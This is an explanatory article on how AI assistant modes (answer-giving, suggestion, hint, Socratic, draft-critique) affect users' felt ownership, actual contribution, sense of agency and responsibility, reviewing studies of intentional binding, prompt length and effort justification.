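# Assistant design and users' sense of authorship and agency

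## What authorship, agency and responsibility mean when an AI helps

AI assistants are programs that respond to requests in ordinary language, and most now run on large language models. People use them to write letters, solve exercises, plan projects and check code. An assistant can help with the same task in different ways. For example, it can produce finished text, suggest one sentence at a time, or comment on what the user has already written. The form the help takes is called the assistance mode. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study whether the mode affects how much people feel the result is their own work, how much of it actually is, and whether they are willing to take responsibility for it.

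### One request, five modes

Suppose a volunteer who runs a village library wants £4,000 from a local charity so the library can open on Saturdays. The charity asks for a 300-word written request.

In answer-giving mode, the volunteer types a line or two about the library and the sum, and the assistant writes all 300 words. The volunteer reads them, carefully or not, and sends them.

In suggestion mode, the volunteer writes in an editor and asks for a sentence when stuck. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built such an editor. Clicking a button places one sentence at the cursor in light grey. The writer can press Tab to accept it, which turns it black like the rest of the draft, or ignore it and keep typing.

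In hint mode, the assistant helps the user part of the way to a solution and leaves the rest to them. It might point out that charities usually want to know who will benefit and how the applicant will count them. The volunteer still has to answer both questions for this library and write the paragraph.

In Socratic mode, the assistant replies mainly with questions meant to lead the user to their own answer. For example, it might ask a volunteer, "Who cannot come on weekdays, and how do you know?" In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) designed a strict version called Elenchus, in which the model questions the user's premises and refuses to give answers.

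In draft-critique mode, the volunteer writes all 300 words first. The assistant then comments on the draft but doesn't rewrite any of it. For instance, it might point out that the volunteer asks for £4,000 in the second paragraph without explaining what the money buys. User Echo, another of Chen and Gero's designs, is close to this because users must write a tentative answer before the model replies. But the reply adds new ideas as well as feedback, so User Echo mixes critique with answer-giving.

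| Mode | Goal | Ideas | Wording | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-giving | Volunteer | Mostly assistant | Assistant | Volunteer, on text they did not write |
| Suggestion | Volunteer | Both | Both | Volunteer, sentence by sentence and then as a whole |
| Hint | Volunteer | Volunteer, along lines the assistant points out | Volunteer | Volunteer |
| Socratic | Volunteer | Volunteer, in reply to questions | Volunteer | Volunteer, perhaps with further questions |
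| Draft-critique | Volunteer | Volunteer | Volunteer | Assistant comments, volunteer decides |

These are typical cases, and the mode alone does not determine how the work is divided. A volunteer who types four careful arguments into the prompt has supplied the ideas, even in answer-giving mode. A hint that lists every good reason for Saturday opening leaves the volunteer little to do except the wording.

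The table's columns roughly follow Flower and Hayes's 1981 model of writing, which *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) uses to sort AI writing tools. In this model, planning means setting goals and finding and organising ideas, translating means turning the ideas into prose, and reviewing means evaluating and revising the prose. A fourth process, monitoring, is the writer's running decision about when to move from one activity to another. The table has no column for monitoring, but Socratic mode leaves the user less of this control than it seems to. The volunteer writes every word, but the assistant's questions largely set the order in which the volunteer thinks about the problem.

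Reza and colleagues also distinguish four design strategies. Active co-writing includes the answer-giving and suggestion modes, structured guidance includes hints and most Socratic tutoring, and critical feedback corresponds to draft-critique. In guided exploration, the system lays out many alternatives and the writer picks among them. This strategy has no exact counterpart in the table, but it falls somewhere between suggestions and hints.

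### Ownership, authorship, agency and responsibility

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not one legally owns it. Pierce, Kostova and Dirks point out in *The State of Psychological Ownership* that people develop this feeling for immaterial things as well as objects, so they can feel it about a text or an argument. It usually develops through controlling something, knowing it closely or investing oneself in it.

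Authorship means being the source of a work's ideas and wording, whether or not one feels like its author (felt authorship) or puts one's name to it (declared authorship). *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) separates the subjective sense of ownership from the declaration of a name in the header or byline. It begins with a traveller in New York who has a language model write a postcard and must then decide whether to sign it. Ghostwriters were producing speeches and autobiographies under other people's names long before AI.

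Some institutions make accountability part of their definition of authorship. For medical papers, *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the guidance of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), sets four conditions that every author must meet: a substantial contribution to the conception, design or data; drafting the work or reviewing it critically; approval of the final version; and agreement to be accountable for its accuracy and integrity. If the charity applied the same rule, a volunteer who glanced at the assistant's text and sent it would fail the second condition, but one who examined the text closely and tested every claim could meet it without writing any of it. ICMJE bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the work. Copyright law defines authorship differently. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that merely providing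 prompts does not make a user the author of the output, as Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) note in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*.

The sense of agency is the experience of causing events through one's own actions. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) follow earlier psychologists in dividing it into a feeling and a judgement. The feeling of agency is an immediate, unreflective background sense of "I did that", which people tend to notice only when an action misfires. The judgement of agency is the considered belief, reported afterwards, that one caused an outcome. The volunteer may have a clear feeling of agency over pressing a key and, a day later, be unsure whether they produced the request.

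Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, divides the concept differently, into agency over decisions, bodily actions and outcomes. Most research has dealt with outcomes and, to a lesser extent, actions. Kong argues that forming and committing to an intention is itself something a person does, and that generative AI can influence people at this early stage. This distinction helps explain suggestion mode. The volunteer accepts each suggestion with a deliberate keystroke, and those keystrokes produce the finished request, but the decision to argue from the loneliness of retired villagers may have started with a grey sentence on the screen.

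Felt responsibility is a person's own sense that they answer for an outcome. Suppose the request states that a third of the village's households have no internet connection, and nobody can find a source for the figure. The charity will hold the volunteer to account whether or not the volunteer feels answerable. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) raises the worry that when an AI-made plan goes wrong, the person who adopted it may try to shift the blame to the machine rather than accept responsibility for the choice. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* endorses the view that the sense of agency guides how people attribute responsibility, but the connection is loose. A treasurer who countersigns the request can feel answerable for every number in it without any sense of having produced the text.

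These attitudes can also combine in other ways. The volunteer might sign the assistant's text but feel that it belongs to someone else. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) also distinguishes claiming authorship from feeling ownership. They might feel in full control of a text whose argument came from the machine. Or they might proudly call the request their own and still say that the AI made up the false figure. A design can change one of these attitudes without changing the others, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the rest.

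### How researchers measure them

The simplest instrument is a rating scale. Chen and Gero ask people how far they agree, from 1 to 5, with the statement "I feel a strong sense of personal ownership over this writing." To measure agency, researchers similarly ask whether people felt in control or caused the outcome. But users attach different meanings to these words, so two people who both answer 4 may be reporting different things. The definitions of ownership that Chen and Gero collected in interviews include doing most of the work, having the ideas, choosing the wording, doing the thinking, steering the output, and being able to defend the text under questioning. For agency, the questionnaire in *The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) covers general beliefs about being in control of one's mind, body and surroundings, so it would reveal little about a particular funding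 request.

Psychologists can infer a person's sense of agency without asking about it by measuring intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer in time than they were. But Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, found no correlation between such indirect measures and explicit ratings, and *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cautions that their relevance to social ideas of responsibility is unclear. These measures also suit a key press followed by a tone much better than half an hour of writing.

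Researchers can measure actual contribution by counting words. Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026) use four counts in *NIRVANA*, a dataset of student essays with full keystroke records: words the human added (HA), human-written words deleted (HD), words pasted from ChatGPT (GP), and pasted words the human later deleted (GD). They calculate two ratios from these counts.

Human Contribution Ratio = (HA − HD) / ((HA − HD) + (GP − GD))

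Human Edit Ratio = (HA + HD + GD) / (HA + HD + GP + GD)

The contribution ratio is the human share of the words in the final text. The edit ratio is the human share of all the words added and deleted during writing. If the volunteer writes 300 words unaided, asks the assistant to correct the spelling, and replaces the draft with the corrected 300-word version, the contribution ratio is 0, the same as if the assistant had written everything from a one-line prompt. The edit ratio distinguishes the two cases, at 600/900, or about 0.67, for the corrected draft and 0 for the pasted answer. Both ratios equal 1 if the volunteer reads an AI-written request and retypes its argument in fresh words, even though the ideas came from the AI. Jelson and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and added a replay tool so that researchers can watch how a text was written.

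A more ambitious approach tries to estimate the human share from the prompt and the final text alone. In 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed a score based on surprisal, a measure of how improbable each word is under a language model. If a text has 100 units of surprisal without the user's prompt and 40 with it, the prompt accounts for 60% of the total and the score is 0.6. Amin and colleagues show that this score is a poor guide to authorship because it is an average weighted by surprisal, so rare strings count heavily whatever they mean. In their worked example, the body of an article has 400 units and scores 0.40. Adding random codes that the prompt told the model to copy, which have 100 units and score 0.95, raises the overall score to 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51, even though the user has contributed nothing more of substance.

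Even with better scoring, a transcript cannot establish who wrote the prompt. The volunteer may have thought up its arguments or pasted them from another chatbot. If the same transcript is consistent with a true contribution of *c* and a true contribution of zero, any single estimate must be wrong by at least *c*/2 in one of the two cases. Amin and colleagues conclude that claims about who contributed what need records of the process, such as revision histories and authenticated logs. Asking the writer is not a reliable substitute. Zhang and colleagues observe that users can lose track of what came from them once accepted suggestions blend into the draft.

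Recall tests measure how much of their text writers remember. Chen and Gero have participants do 50 easy sums, to clear short-term memory, and then write down as much of their own text as they can. Two researchers score each segment 0, 0.5 or 1. Participants then take a recognition test, picking their own sentence out of four; the decoys are a paraphrase, a reversal of the meaning and a sentence on another topic. Good recall suggests that a person engaged with the text, but it doesn't show where the text came from. For example, a volunteer could score well by studying the assistant's request before a meeting with the charity.

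Readiness to answer for errors is the hardest to measure. Researchers can ask whether people would sign the text, defend it or correct it, but it is easy to say yes when they won't have to follow through. Researchers can also plant a false figure and record whether the user checks it. This has the advantage of measuring behaviour, but a user may check out of distrust of the AI, and a conscientious user may miss an error they lack the knowledge to spot. Willingness to disclose AI use is a poor proxy. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a separate dimension, because stigma or fear of losing credit can keep even users who are proud of the text from disclosing that they used AI.

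### The question in testable form

A clean test of whether a given mode raises felt ownership, actual contribution, or readiness to check the result and answer for it would compare that mode with answer-giving on the same task. It would assign people to modes at random, keep the underlying model the same, and measure the three outcomes separately, because they may not change together. Socratic questions could, for example, make the volunteer prouder of the request but no more likely to catch the invented internet figure. The test would also record time and effort, because the hint, Socratic and draft-critique modes usually demand more of both, and a difference between groups might come from the extra time alone.

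People concerned with human oversight of AI care about the answer because oversight depends on a person who understands what a system has produced and is able and willing to change it. One respondent to Wei and colleagues reported being "in the loop" but not "in charge" when reviewing an AI's work. If an assistant's design can give such reviewers control, it matters for safety as well as job satisfaction, but a design that only makes them feel in charge could hide their lack of control.

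## Laboratory studies of the feeling of being in control

Researchers can ask people for their judgement of agency, but people asked about their feeling of agency give a judgement instead. Much of the laboratory work on computers that help people or act for them therefore infers the feeling from intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between an action and its effect.

### Measuring binding

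Interval estimation is now a common way to measure binding. A person presses a key, hears a tone a moment later and estimates the gap between the two. The researcher varies the gap and averages the errors over many trials. If the true gap is 500 milliseconds (ms) and the person judges it to be 440 ms, the error is −60 ms. Researchers usually treat a more negative error as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency. In an older method, people watch a fast-moving clock hand and report where it pointed when they pressed the key or heard the tone. This shows which event's perceived time has shifted, but it takes longer and doesn't suit tasks that require people to look at something else.

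An error of −60 ms is not yet a measure of binding, because people misjudge short gaps even when they have done nothing. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, argue that researchers need a baseline, such as the same gap after an experimenter pushes the person's finger down onto the key. Suppose the person judges that gap to be 450 ms. Then

Binding = (440 − 500) − (450 − 500) = −10 ms

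and the voluntary act accounts for only 10 of the 60 ms. To show that an assistant weakens binding, a researcher would have to work out this difference with and without the assistant and compare the two results. Several studies of computer assistance have no such baseline.

### Early experiments with assisted pointing and autopilots

In a 2012 experiment that Didion and colleagues build on, David Coyle and others tested what happens when a computer helps with a simple movement. They asked 24 people to move a mouse pointer to one of two targets, and hitting the target caused a beep. Software pulled the pointer towards the nearest target at mild, medium or high strength, or not at all. At the highest setting, the pointer travelled to the target even if the hand stopped moving.

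The average timing errors were −16.8 ms with no help, −16.3 ms with mild help, +9.9 ms with medium help and +4.5 ms with high help. Between adjacent levels, only the change from mild to medium help was statistically significant. There therefore seemed to be a threshold: people could accept some help without losing the feeling of agency, but lost much of it once the help passed a certain point. However, the overall effect only just reached significance, the spread between people was about three times the shift, and participants did not rate their own control.

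Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used a more realistic task and collected both measures. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise supervised a simulated aircraft and changed its heading when another plane blocked the route. At the lowest level of automation, they chose the new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level the autopilot chose the heading, at the third it also set it, and at the fourth it also engaged it while the person watched. A message 0.75 to 2.25 seconds later showed whether the manoeuvre had worked.

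As automation increased, people judged the gap before the message to be longer and gave lower ratings for how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. At three of the four levels they pressed the same button to engage the command, but they had done different amounts of the choosing and setting beforehand. Of the early findings, this one bears most directly on writing, because a volunteer who presses "send" on a finished funding request is in much the same position as an operator who only engages the autopilot's plan.

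Berberian and colleagues also found that the two measures agreed closely, with an average correlation of −0.84, and took this as support for binding as a measure of agency. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because they calculated it for each person from only four points, one per automation level, and both measures changed steadily with automation. A strong correlation was therefore almost certain, even if automation affected the two measures in unrelated ways. The timing effect also disappeared at the shortest delay.

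### Instructing a computer that then acts

In both of those experiments, the computer helped with a task that the person was also doing. People who prompt an AI assistant instead give an instruction, and the machine carries it out. Didion and colleagues tested a very simple version of this in two online experiments. They adapted a study of human pairs in which leaders showed binding for a follower's response to their command, but not for the result of that response.

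In the first experiment, with 36 people (35 in the analysis), a key press caused a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved in that direction. In the specific condition, people chose the direction with an arrow key. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. On each trial, they estimated the length of one of the three gaps between successive events. They underestimated the gap between key press and beep, which indicates binding. Their error for the gap between beep and voice did not differ reliably from zero (p = 0.333), and they overestimated the gap between voice and movement (p = 0.005). The experiment therefore found no clear binding for the computer's response.

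That result came from the second experiment, with 50 people (47 in the analysis). Didion and colleagues removed the beep, so the voice responded directly to the key press, and replaced the square with a ghost that won or lost ten points by moving left or right. The average error was −41.9 ms for the gap between the key press and the voice (p = 0.006), and +30.6 ms for the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement (p = 0.059). Choosing the direction did not significantly change either error.

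People rated how far they had caused the ghost to move on a scale from 0 to 4. They mostly gave high ratings when they had chosen the direction and low ratings when they had pressed the space bar. Ratings in the space-bar condition were low whether the ghost won or lost points, so people were not just taking credit for good results.

The p-value of 0.059 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and Didion and colleagues treat the final gap as showing no binding. But the error is positive, so the nearly significant effect is that the gap seemed longer than it was. A larger sample might have confirmed this overestimate, as the first experiment did. Neither experiment shows any sign that people perceived the final outcome as closer in time.

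There is more reason to doubt what the zero point means. Longer gaps produce more negative errors, so Didion and colleagues used regression to remove the effect of gap length and analysed the remaining errors (residuals). In an ordinary regression, residuals average zero across the data set. An error of −41.9 ms therefore means that people judged this gap to be short compared with the other gap in the experiment, and if one gap averages below zero, the other must average above it. The difference between the two is large, and raw errors gave a similar pattern in the first experiment, but without a passive baseline it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from agency. One gap also starts with the person's own key press and the other with a voice from the computer, and a gap that starts with a bodily movement may seem shorter regardless of who caused the outcome.

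The ratings are easier to interpret. They were accurate, because people who picked the direction did control it and those who pressed the space bar did not. Didion and colleagues conclude that the immediate feeling of control is not enough to make users take responsibility, so designers who want that should add friction that makes users reflect. The suggestion is reasonable, but neither experiment tested it, since no participant was prompted to reflect. The specific instruction that raised the ratings was a single choice between left and right, much simpler than the detailed prompts that researchers study as a form of effort.

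### A partner who might act

Le, Burke and Bayliss, in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, found nearly the reverse. In their two online experiments, with 123 and 102 people in the analysis, players had to press the space bar to stop a circle growing on the screen. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if the circle turned red. A tone sounded when they pressed the key, and the circle changed colour about a second later. Players reproduced the length of this gap by holding down the space bar, then rated their control from 1 to 100.

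In some blocks people played alone, and in others they had a partner called Bobby, a program shown as a smiling face that could also stop the circle. Bobby acted on at most 30% of trials, and only late in the circle's growth. The analysis included only trials on which the player had stopped the circle, and on each of these a message had just told the player so.

| | Control, alone | Control, with Bobby | Judged gap ÷ true gap, alone | Judged gap ÷ true gap, with Bobby |
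|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 68.7 | 63.5 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Experiment 2 | 71.6 | 62.0 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

People reported less control when their partner, Bobby, could have acted but didn't. Yet they judged the gap between action and outcome to be shorter, which researchers usually interpret as a stronger feeling of agency. In the second experiment, Le and colleagues added blocks in which Bobby watched but could not intervene. Control ratings in these blocks were close to those for playing alone, so Bobby's ability to act lowered reported control.

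The evidence for this result is much stronger for the ratings than for binding. Le and colleagues report Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit a difference than no difference. By their convention, values between one third and 3 are inconclusive. The two experiments together gave a factor above 1,000 for the ratings but only 3 for binding, at the edge of the inconclusive range. Binding also did not differ reliably between when Bobby watched and when he could act, so there is little evidence that his ability to act strengthened it.

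Le and colleagues suggest that binding grew because players had more choice, since they could have left the job to Bobby when he was present. Other research on choice is mixed. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) cites one study in which more options strengthened binding and another in which having a choice changed people's ratings but not their judgments of timing.

The ghost game, in which the person gave an instruction and the computer produced the outcome, is closer to prompting an assistant for a draft. In the circle game, the person produced the outcome but the computer might have done so instead, which resembles typing in an editor that could finish the sentence at any moment. If the ratings carry over, a writer might feel less in control of a sentence they wrote themselves just because the assistant was ready to write it.

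In a third arrangement, the computer physically moved the person's hand. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, had 46 students steer a cursor with a motorised arm to press one of two virtual buttons. They worked alone, jointly with another student, or jointly with a computer that picked a button at random and pulled the arm towards it. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average agency rating was 2.57 alone, 0.24 with another student and −2.24 with the computer. Their estimates of time gaps that averaged 500 ms hardly differed, with means of about 495 ms alone and 488 ms with the computer. Within the human pairs, students who reported more agency showed stronger binding, but no such link appeared with the computer.

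In three recent studies of people working with computers, timing measures and users' ratings disagreed, each time in a different way. A designer who looked only at timing would conclude that Bobby made players feel more in control and that being dragged to a button made no difference, while the ratings alone would suggest that Bobby made players feel less in control and that the students' sense of agency fell sharply. Bergström et al. (2022) had already warned that it is unclear whether timing measures and users' reports concern control in the same sense.

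### Agency or perceived causation?

One explanation for these conflicts is that binding does not measure agency at all. The name "intentional binding" comes from work by Patrick Haggard and colleagues in 2002. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* recounts that they found the perceived gap between the two events shrank when people moved voluntarily but grew when a magnetic pulse to the brain triggered the movement. This suggested that the intention to act made the events seem closer together.

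The rival account relies only on beliefs about cause and effect. People expect causes to come shortly before their effects, so they perceive two events as closer together when they take them to be causally linked. A voluntary key press followed by a tone is a clear case of causation, but so is any other reliable sequence. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the longer perceived gap after the magnetic pulse also fits causal inference well and is hard to explain by intention. It also concludes that where studies find an effect of intention, the effect is rather small.

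To separate the two accounts, researchers compare voluntary and involuntary movements that have the same effect. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in virtual reality in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*. Participants pressed a button to switch on a light bulb, had an experimenter press their finger down, or simply watched one event follow another. Both kinds of press shortened the perceived gap between the two events compared with watching, and it made no difference who did the pressing. When the team reanalysed the data in 2026, the Bayes factors for a difference between voluntary and forced presses were 0.11 for a nearby bulb and 0.27 for a distant one, which count as evidence against a difference.

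If a forced press makes the gap seem as short as a chosen one does, then in the ghost game a gap that starts with any press should seem shorter than one that starts with a computer's voice. Didion and colleagues found this pattern, but it would appear even if people felt the same agency over the voice and the ghost.

Other studies of this question have had conflicting results. Suzuki and others reported in 2019 that people showed the same binding when they passively watched a virtual copy of their own arm press the button. Wiesing and Zimmermann repeated that study in *Intentional binding* (2024), and Le and colleagues cite their findings as contrary to it. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, another virtual-reality study, found that gaps seemed longer after active movements than after passive ones at two of its three delays. The paper concludes that participants had no implicit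 sense of agency. The result could equally mean that the measure failed, and the timing data alone can't show which explanation is right.

Haggard's group now defends a narrower claim. Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025), in *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, accept that any two associated events may bind, but argue that voluntary action can add some further binding. They cite a 2019 meta-analysis that found this effect as well as others, notably that of predictability. *Motor beta oscillations contribute to the temporal binding effect*, a study of 28 people, adds some support by finding that a brain rhythm linked to movement predicted how strongly each action and tone would bind. The participants made every movement themselves, however, so the study suggests that movement matters without isolating the effect of intention.

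Even if the narrower claim is right, binding is a poor measure of how much control a person has. Seghezzi and colleagues had people learn by trial and error when to harvest a virtual crop. Binding fell as they learned, at least when the feedback was forgiving and the tone was unrelated to the task, whereas people's own reports of control usually rise as they get better at something. On present evidence, a shortened gap is a fair sign that someone perceives two events as connected, and it may also reflect, to a small degree, that they acted on purpose, but it can't show that they feel responsible for what happened.

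### Measuring agency over decisions

Kong, who also led the light-bulb studies, proposes measuring agency over decisions directly. This decision-level agency covers both originating a decision and committing to it. A person can have it when they silently settle on an option or decide not to act, and it is separate from their confidence that the decision was right.

Kong proposes experiments but has not yet run them. In one, people would make choices privately, some on their own and some after an "AI agent" had strongly suggested an option. Kong predicts that the suggestion will lower ratings of decision-level agency but leave measures of the outcome unchanged. Another would test whether a purely mental act produces a measurable sense of agency by having people commit to one of two options without moving.

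This fits writing and reasoning better than a key-press task does, because much of what matters in the library's funding request is deciding what to ask for, which villagers to mention and which figures to trust. The autopilot study also supports the idea, since taking away the choice of heading lowered people's ratings even though they still pressed the same button.

But the proposal may miss some of the influence it is meant to detect. Toida draws on research into forcing, the techniques magicians use to steer a spectator towards a particular card while the spectator feels free to take any. In experiments, people still reported that the steered choice was their own. An assistant could steer users in the same way by opening with one line of argument or leaving an option off its list. An obvious suggestion might then lower ratings of decision-level agency, as Kong predicts, while a hidden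 one left them high, so high ratings would be least trustworthy where the influence was hardest to see.

The definition also combines originating an idea with committing to it, which are often separate in writing. Suppose the assistant suggests arguing from the loneliness of retired villagers. The volunteer thinks about it, checks with two neighbours and decides it is the strongest case. They did not originate the argument but have committed to it, arguably with more thought than they gave to their own ideas. Asking only whether the decision was theirs would obscure this difference. Toida distinguishes "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided". A study of co-writing could ask about all three for each main claim in a text, then compare the answers with a record of where the claim first appeared.

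The proposed experiments are also hard to apply to writing, because participants choose between two options at a single moment. A report involves dozens of decisions, some so gradual that the writer could not say when they made them. Writers often discover what they want to argue while drafting, then abandon it a page later. Decision-level agency is better to measure than the timing of a key press, but researchers have not yet shown that they can measure it in a task like writing a report.

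### From a key press to a report

Researchers could measure binding in a writing tool's suggestion mode by delaying the change from grey to black text after the writer presses Tab to accept a sentence, then asking the writer to estimate the gap. A short estimate would suggest that the writer connected the key press with the change on the screen, but it would not show whether they regarded the sentence's argument as their own. A whole essay has no single action or effect to time, and the longest gap in any of these experiments was 2.25 seconds. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) found that researchers in human-computer interaction use "agency" for many different things, from the implicit experience of causing an outcome to material influence over a situation, so a result about one may not apply to the others.

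The ratings carry over better, because a researcher can ask the same question about an essay. They suggest that people feel less like the cause of an outcome when a machine makes the choices leading up to it, even if they give the final command themselves. If this holds for the library, a volunteer who picks the argument and has the assistant write it up will feel more like the cause of the request than one who types "write a funding request". None of these experiments tested that, and none compared hints, Socratic questions or critiques with direct answers. The participants also didn't have to answer for mistakes, as people who supervise AI systems do.

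People in the laboratory also knew unusually clearly who had done what. In the ghost game, they knew whether their key set the direction. The students with the motorised arms learned at the start of each block who would share the cursor. After each round with Bobby, an on-screen message showed who had stopped the circle. Someone rereading a report they wrote with an assistant has to work out from memory who did what.

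## Theories and tests of effort as a source of ownership

Writers usually remember whether the work was hard, even when they can't remember which sentences came from the assistant. People tend to value things more after working for them, so an assistant that leaves more of the work to its users might make them feel more ownership of the result. But psychologists explain this effect in several ways, and the explanations have different implications for what kind of effort would help.

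### Three accounts of why effort matters

Effort justification is the tendency to value something more because one has worked or suffered for it. In the classic experiment, reported in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills recruited 63 college women to join discussions about the psychology of sex. Some had to pass an "embarrassment test" first. In the severe version, they read 12 obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the experimenter. In the mild version, they read five words related to sex but not obscene. A control group joined without a test. All the women then listened through headphones to what they believed was a live discussion, but was really a recording that Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could.

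The women rated the discussion and the people in it on 17 scales, for a maximum total of 255. The average was 195.3 after the severe test, 171.1 after the mild one and 166.7 with no test, and the last two did not differ reliably. Aronson and Mills explained the result by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. A woman who had gone through something painful to join a boring group could ease the discomfort by deciding that the group was interesting. Women who took the mild test had little to justify. Because the researchers assigned the tests at random, the result can't be due to keener people putting up with more. Gerard and Mathewson, in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966), modified the experiment to rule out other explanations. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated it with 70 people and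 found that the effect of severity depended on whether they received a reward for completing the task.

The embarrassment test contributed nothing to the discussion, so effort justification implies that even a pointless obstacle, if it is unpleasant enough, can make people like what comes after it.

The IKEA effect is the extra value people place on things they have made themselves. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) gave 52 people a plain black storage box, either to assemble or already built. Each person then bid on their box. The researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price, which gave people a reason to bid what the box was worth to them. Builders bid 78 cents on average and the others 48 cents. The boxes were identical and couldn't be customized, so the builders didn't bid more because their boxes suited their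 tastes better.

Effort alone was not enough, however. In another experiment, 118 people bid on their own small Lego set and on their partner's. Those who had built their set bid 84 cents for it and 42 cents for their partner's. Those who had built their set and then taken it apart bid 43 cents for it and 29 cents for their partner's, a difference that was not statistically significant. This second group had spent more time on their sets, so if value rose with effort they should have bid at least as much as the builders. Norton and colleagues also had 39 people assemble a storage box, and stopped some of them before the last two steps. People who finished bid $1.46 for their box, and people who were stopped bid $0.59. This is weaker evidence, because an unfinished box is a worse product whoever worked on it, and nobody bid on an unfinished box that someone else had started. Norton and colleagues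 conclude that work raises value when it succeeds, probably in part because finishing something makes people feel competent.

The theory of psychological ownership explains why something comes to feel like "mine", rather than why people like it or would pay for it. Pierce and colleagues trace the feeling to three motives: wanting to have an effect on the world, a sense of who one is, and a place of one's own. Effort counts as a way of investing oneself, but control and close knowledge matter too. A person could therefore feel that a text is theirs after making a few decisive choices about it, or work hard on somebody else's plan without feeling that the result is theirs.

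All three accounts are older than today's AI assistants. Applied to writing with one, they predict roughly the following.

| What the user does | Effort justification | IKEA effect | Psychological ownership theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets through an unpleasant step that adds nothing to the text | Values the text more | Little gain, because the step makes nothing | Little gain, except from the time invested |
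| Works hard on a text but never finishes it | Values the text more | No gain | Some ownership, from knowing the text and investing in it |
| Makes a few quick choices that shape the text | No gain | Little gain | More ownership |

### Longer prompts

Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, varied how much people had to write before a language model produced a story for them. Each of 31 participants produced four stories of 150 to 200 words, each about three assigned nouns. They wrote one story themselves and prompted the model for the other three. The table shows their average ratings, all on a scale from 1 to 7.

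| What the participant wrote | Ownership | Mental demand | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3-word prompt | 1.80 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | 2.68 | 3.39 |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 3.90 | 3.94 |
| The whole story, without AI | 6.29 | 4.10 | 4.35 |

The ownership score averages ratings of personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection, so it can't show whether felt responsibility changed separately from the feeling that the story was "mine". The four ratings were, however, closely related.

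Longer prompts took more thought, but they also contained more of the participant's own story. Of the 62 prompts with at least 50 words, 58 included plot details and four contained only instructions. The finished stories also resembled the longer prompts more closely. The increase in ownership could therefore have come from either the effort or the personal content.

The last two rows of the table are more informative. Writing a long prompt and writing the whole story did not differ significantly in mental demand or effort, yet ownership was 1.7 points higher when people wrote the story themselves. Effort therefore can't explain the whole gap. People who wrote the story also chose its final wording and knew that no AI had been involved.

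In a second experiment, with 34 new people, Joshi and Vogel tested whether longer prompts would close the gap. Average ownership was 4.69 for prompts of 150–200 words, 4.70 for 175–200 words and 4.54 for 200–250 words, compared with 6.19 for stories written alone. Ownership had plateaued, even though some prompts were now longer than the stories. But the longer prompts didn't feel meaningfully harder to write. Once a prompt contains the whole plot, extra words may add little effort and little of the writer's own content, so the plateau fits both explanations.

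### Making short prompts harder to send

People who use AI to save time are unlikely to accept a 150-word minimum. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2026) therefore tested two interfaces that allowed short prompts but made them tedious to send. Users had to fill a gauge, either by writing 150 words or by writing fewer and then, depending on the interface, holding down the send button for up to 60 seconds or moving a slider up and down as many as 225 times. A 15-word prompt required holding the button for 54 seconds or moving the slider 203 times.

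The 29 participants' median prompt was 15 words long with an ordinary send button, 35 with the delay and 49 with the slider. Their median ownership, now on a scale from 0 to 100, was 28 with the ordinary button, 41 with the delay and 47.5 with the slider. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so some of the increase may have come from getting used to the task.

Effort justification could explain this result, since moving a slider adds nothing to a story. Describing the slider, one participant reported "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it". But people could avoid the slider by writing more, and another participant thought it had encouraged them to put more of themselves into the story. The effect of the pointless effort would be easier to judge by comparing people who moved the slider and left their prompt alone with people who expanded their prompt instead.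 Joshi and Vogel did not compare these groups, only the interfaces. Sixteen of the 29 sent a prompt as long as the one they had when they first reached for the slider, though five of these had already written 150 words.

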